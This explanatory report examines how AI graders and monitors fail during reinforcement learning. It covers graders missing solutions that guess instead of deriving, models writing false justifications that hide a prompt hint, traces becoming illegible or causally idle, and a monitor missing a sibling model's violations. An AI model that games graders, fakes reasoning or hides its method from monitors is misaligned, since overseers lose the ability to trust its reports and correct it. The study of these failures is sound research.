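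Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how well AI graders detect solutions that skip the required reasoning. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems as clean or "hacked", meaning that a guess, a search or a remembered formula replaced the derivation the problem was meant to test. A panel of AI graders missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. When the researchers examined the errors of an earlier single grader, they found that it judged whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had carried out the decisive steps. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The grader accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

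People share some of these biases, such as a liking for longer answers, so one could also object that a grader's approval still matches theirs. But the argument concerns what people conclude after checking a method, and someone who skims the polished guess and likes it hasn't checked the method. Even if everyone liked the guess, its method would still give the wrong answer for six points on a circle.

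The biases that graders share may matter more. Ren and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini and Claude had a kappa of 0.81 with each other on a sample of 300 solutions. The best panel had a kappa of only 0.55 with the experts, on the solutions the researchers used to tune it.

This also limits how much a held-out grader can help. Such a grader can reveal biases that it doesn't share, as the Scale AI panel did, but in the study by Liu and colleagues, the refusals with invented rules also fooled the held-out GPT-4.1. Voting added little in Ren's tests because the best single grader already reached a kappa of 0.53. Replacing one panel member with a weaker model lowered agreement to 0.46 or less.

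Many of the remaining errors arose because the grader couldn't redo the scientific work. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81%. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the figure matched, but it never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which it needed to rule out. A grader needs knowledge of these other salts to notice the omission, and a held-out grader that lacks the same knowledge would also approve the solution.

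Early stopping ends training before the policy has moved far, so the grader's approval keeps more of its value as evidence. Stopping early can't remove errors that the grader made from the start, and it gives up any real gains from further training. The training grader's score often keeps rising, so the developer needs another signal for when to stop. If that signal is a held-out grader's score, and the developer uses it repeatedly to choose checkpoints, prompts and penalties, those choices start to favour text that the held-out grader overrates. This effect is much weaker than that of training, but it grows with every choice.

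### When no grader reads the trace

Developers can also hide the private reasoning trace from graders. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out what the company calls initial guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. The accidental grading that Redwood Research reviewed shows that OpenAI has not always met this recommendation.

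When no grader scores the reasoning trace, approval covers only the final response. The trace then offers separate evidence about the model's method, because it hasn't been rewarded for looking good. But training can still change the trace.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with rewards that depended only on the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, and a program checked the answers. To find out whether the model used its trace, they cut it off after each token and made the model answer at once. Their measure is

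CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms. If it is 0.9 throughout, CIR is zero, and the answer was settled before the model wrote any reasoning.

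CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second measure, how well another model could work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question, fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, probably because the model needed the reasoning there. No AI grader took part in the training, so a grader's bias can't explain the decline. The models were small, though, and had no earlier training in writing long traces.

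Answer-only rewards can also produce misleading traces. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed a hint in the prompt. The models often invented false justifications instead of mentioning the hint. A fluent final response can also follow an illegible trace. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote traces with nonsensical phrases and random words, then returned to coherent prose for the final response. Claude models wrote more legible traces, so reinforcement learning on answers may not be the only cause.

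The evidence from larger models is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, caused no meaningful loss of monitorability, the ability to predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Pachocki et al. (2026), also at OpenAI, later found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning trace contains. They call this control an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

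Answer-only rewards can also improve reasoning that nobody grades. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn to judge whether a solution succeeds and are rewarded only for the verdict. It proves a minimum for how much information their reasoning must contain about which steps are correct. The minimum is the information the reasoning gives about the outcome, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correctness of every step is known. If the reasoning gives 0.9 bits about the outcome and 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain, it must contain at least 0.8 bits about the steps. If 0.8 bits of uncertainty remain, the minimum falls to 0.1 bits. Answer-only rewards therefore support good reasoning best on tasks where only valid steps lead to the right answer.

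Yu and colleagues repaired most of the damage either by training the model on a few good traces before reinforcement learning or by adding rewards for their two measures, which kept accuracy at the same level. But measuring whether a trace is sufficient requires another model to read it, so rewarding sufficiency brings back some of the pressure that the OpenAI guideline is meant to avoid. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid this by rewarding traces that carry information about the model's own output, which requires no monitor or labels. The reward made traces easier to monitor again in three models whose traces earlier training had degraded.

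A readable trace can still mislead its reader. Exame also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked logs of violations by GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same family. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI published neither the number of logs nor an explanation, and traces have helped monitors in other tests, so this result may not apply to other settings.

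### Guess-and-check under answer-only rewards

Grading only final answers avoids an AI grader's bias toward certain writing styles, but it also gives no credit for a good method. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) points out that models rewarded for final answers can learn shortcuts such as memorized patterns.

A model that can't solve a problem has an incentive to guess. Giving up earns 0, while a guess that is right one time in eight earns 0.125 on average. When one guess in a group of eight succeeds and the other seven responses fail, GRPO gives the lucky guess the maximum advantage, the same as it would give a proof.

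Ren and colleagues suggest that this incentive explains the hacked solutions in their study. In finished models, the panel flagged as hacked 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across eleven models, 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers to harder problems came from hacked solutions. These rates are probably too low, since the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false flags.

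But the researchers present the role of reinforcement learning as a conjecture and trained no models to test it. Some of their results suggest that other causes matter. GPT-4.1, the least accurate model, produced the most hacked solutions (60.4%), so a lack of ability probably contributes. Successive GPT and Gemini versions hacked less. Claude Opus also hacked less with each version until 4.8, when its rate rose from 20.4% to 35.2%. Outsiders don't know how the rewards changed between these versions.

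The label "hacked" also covers some methods that people might endorse. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using the intended number theory. Yet every whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is right. A reward that penalized this search would enforce a preference for conventional derivations.

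The researchers also told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the hack rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived changed little, from 34.7% to 31.3%. On these problems, the models had mostly guessed when they had no derivation, so penalizing guesses during training might teach them to abstain more than to reason better. On competition mathematics, one set of instructions raised the share of correct, properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that a penalty could help on problems the models are able to solve.

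Step-by-step grading would not necessarily detect the guesses, because a numerical search can be free of wrong steps and a clean derivation may contain small slips. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on correct solutions, it found errors in 85% of the hacked ones and 53% of the clean ones.
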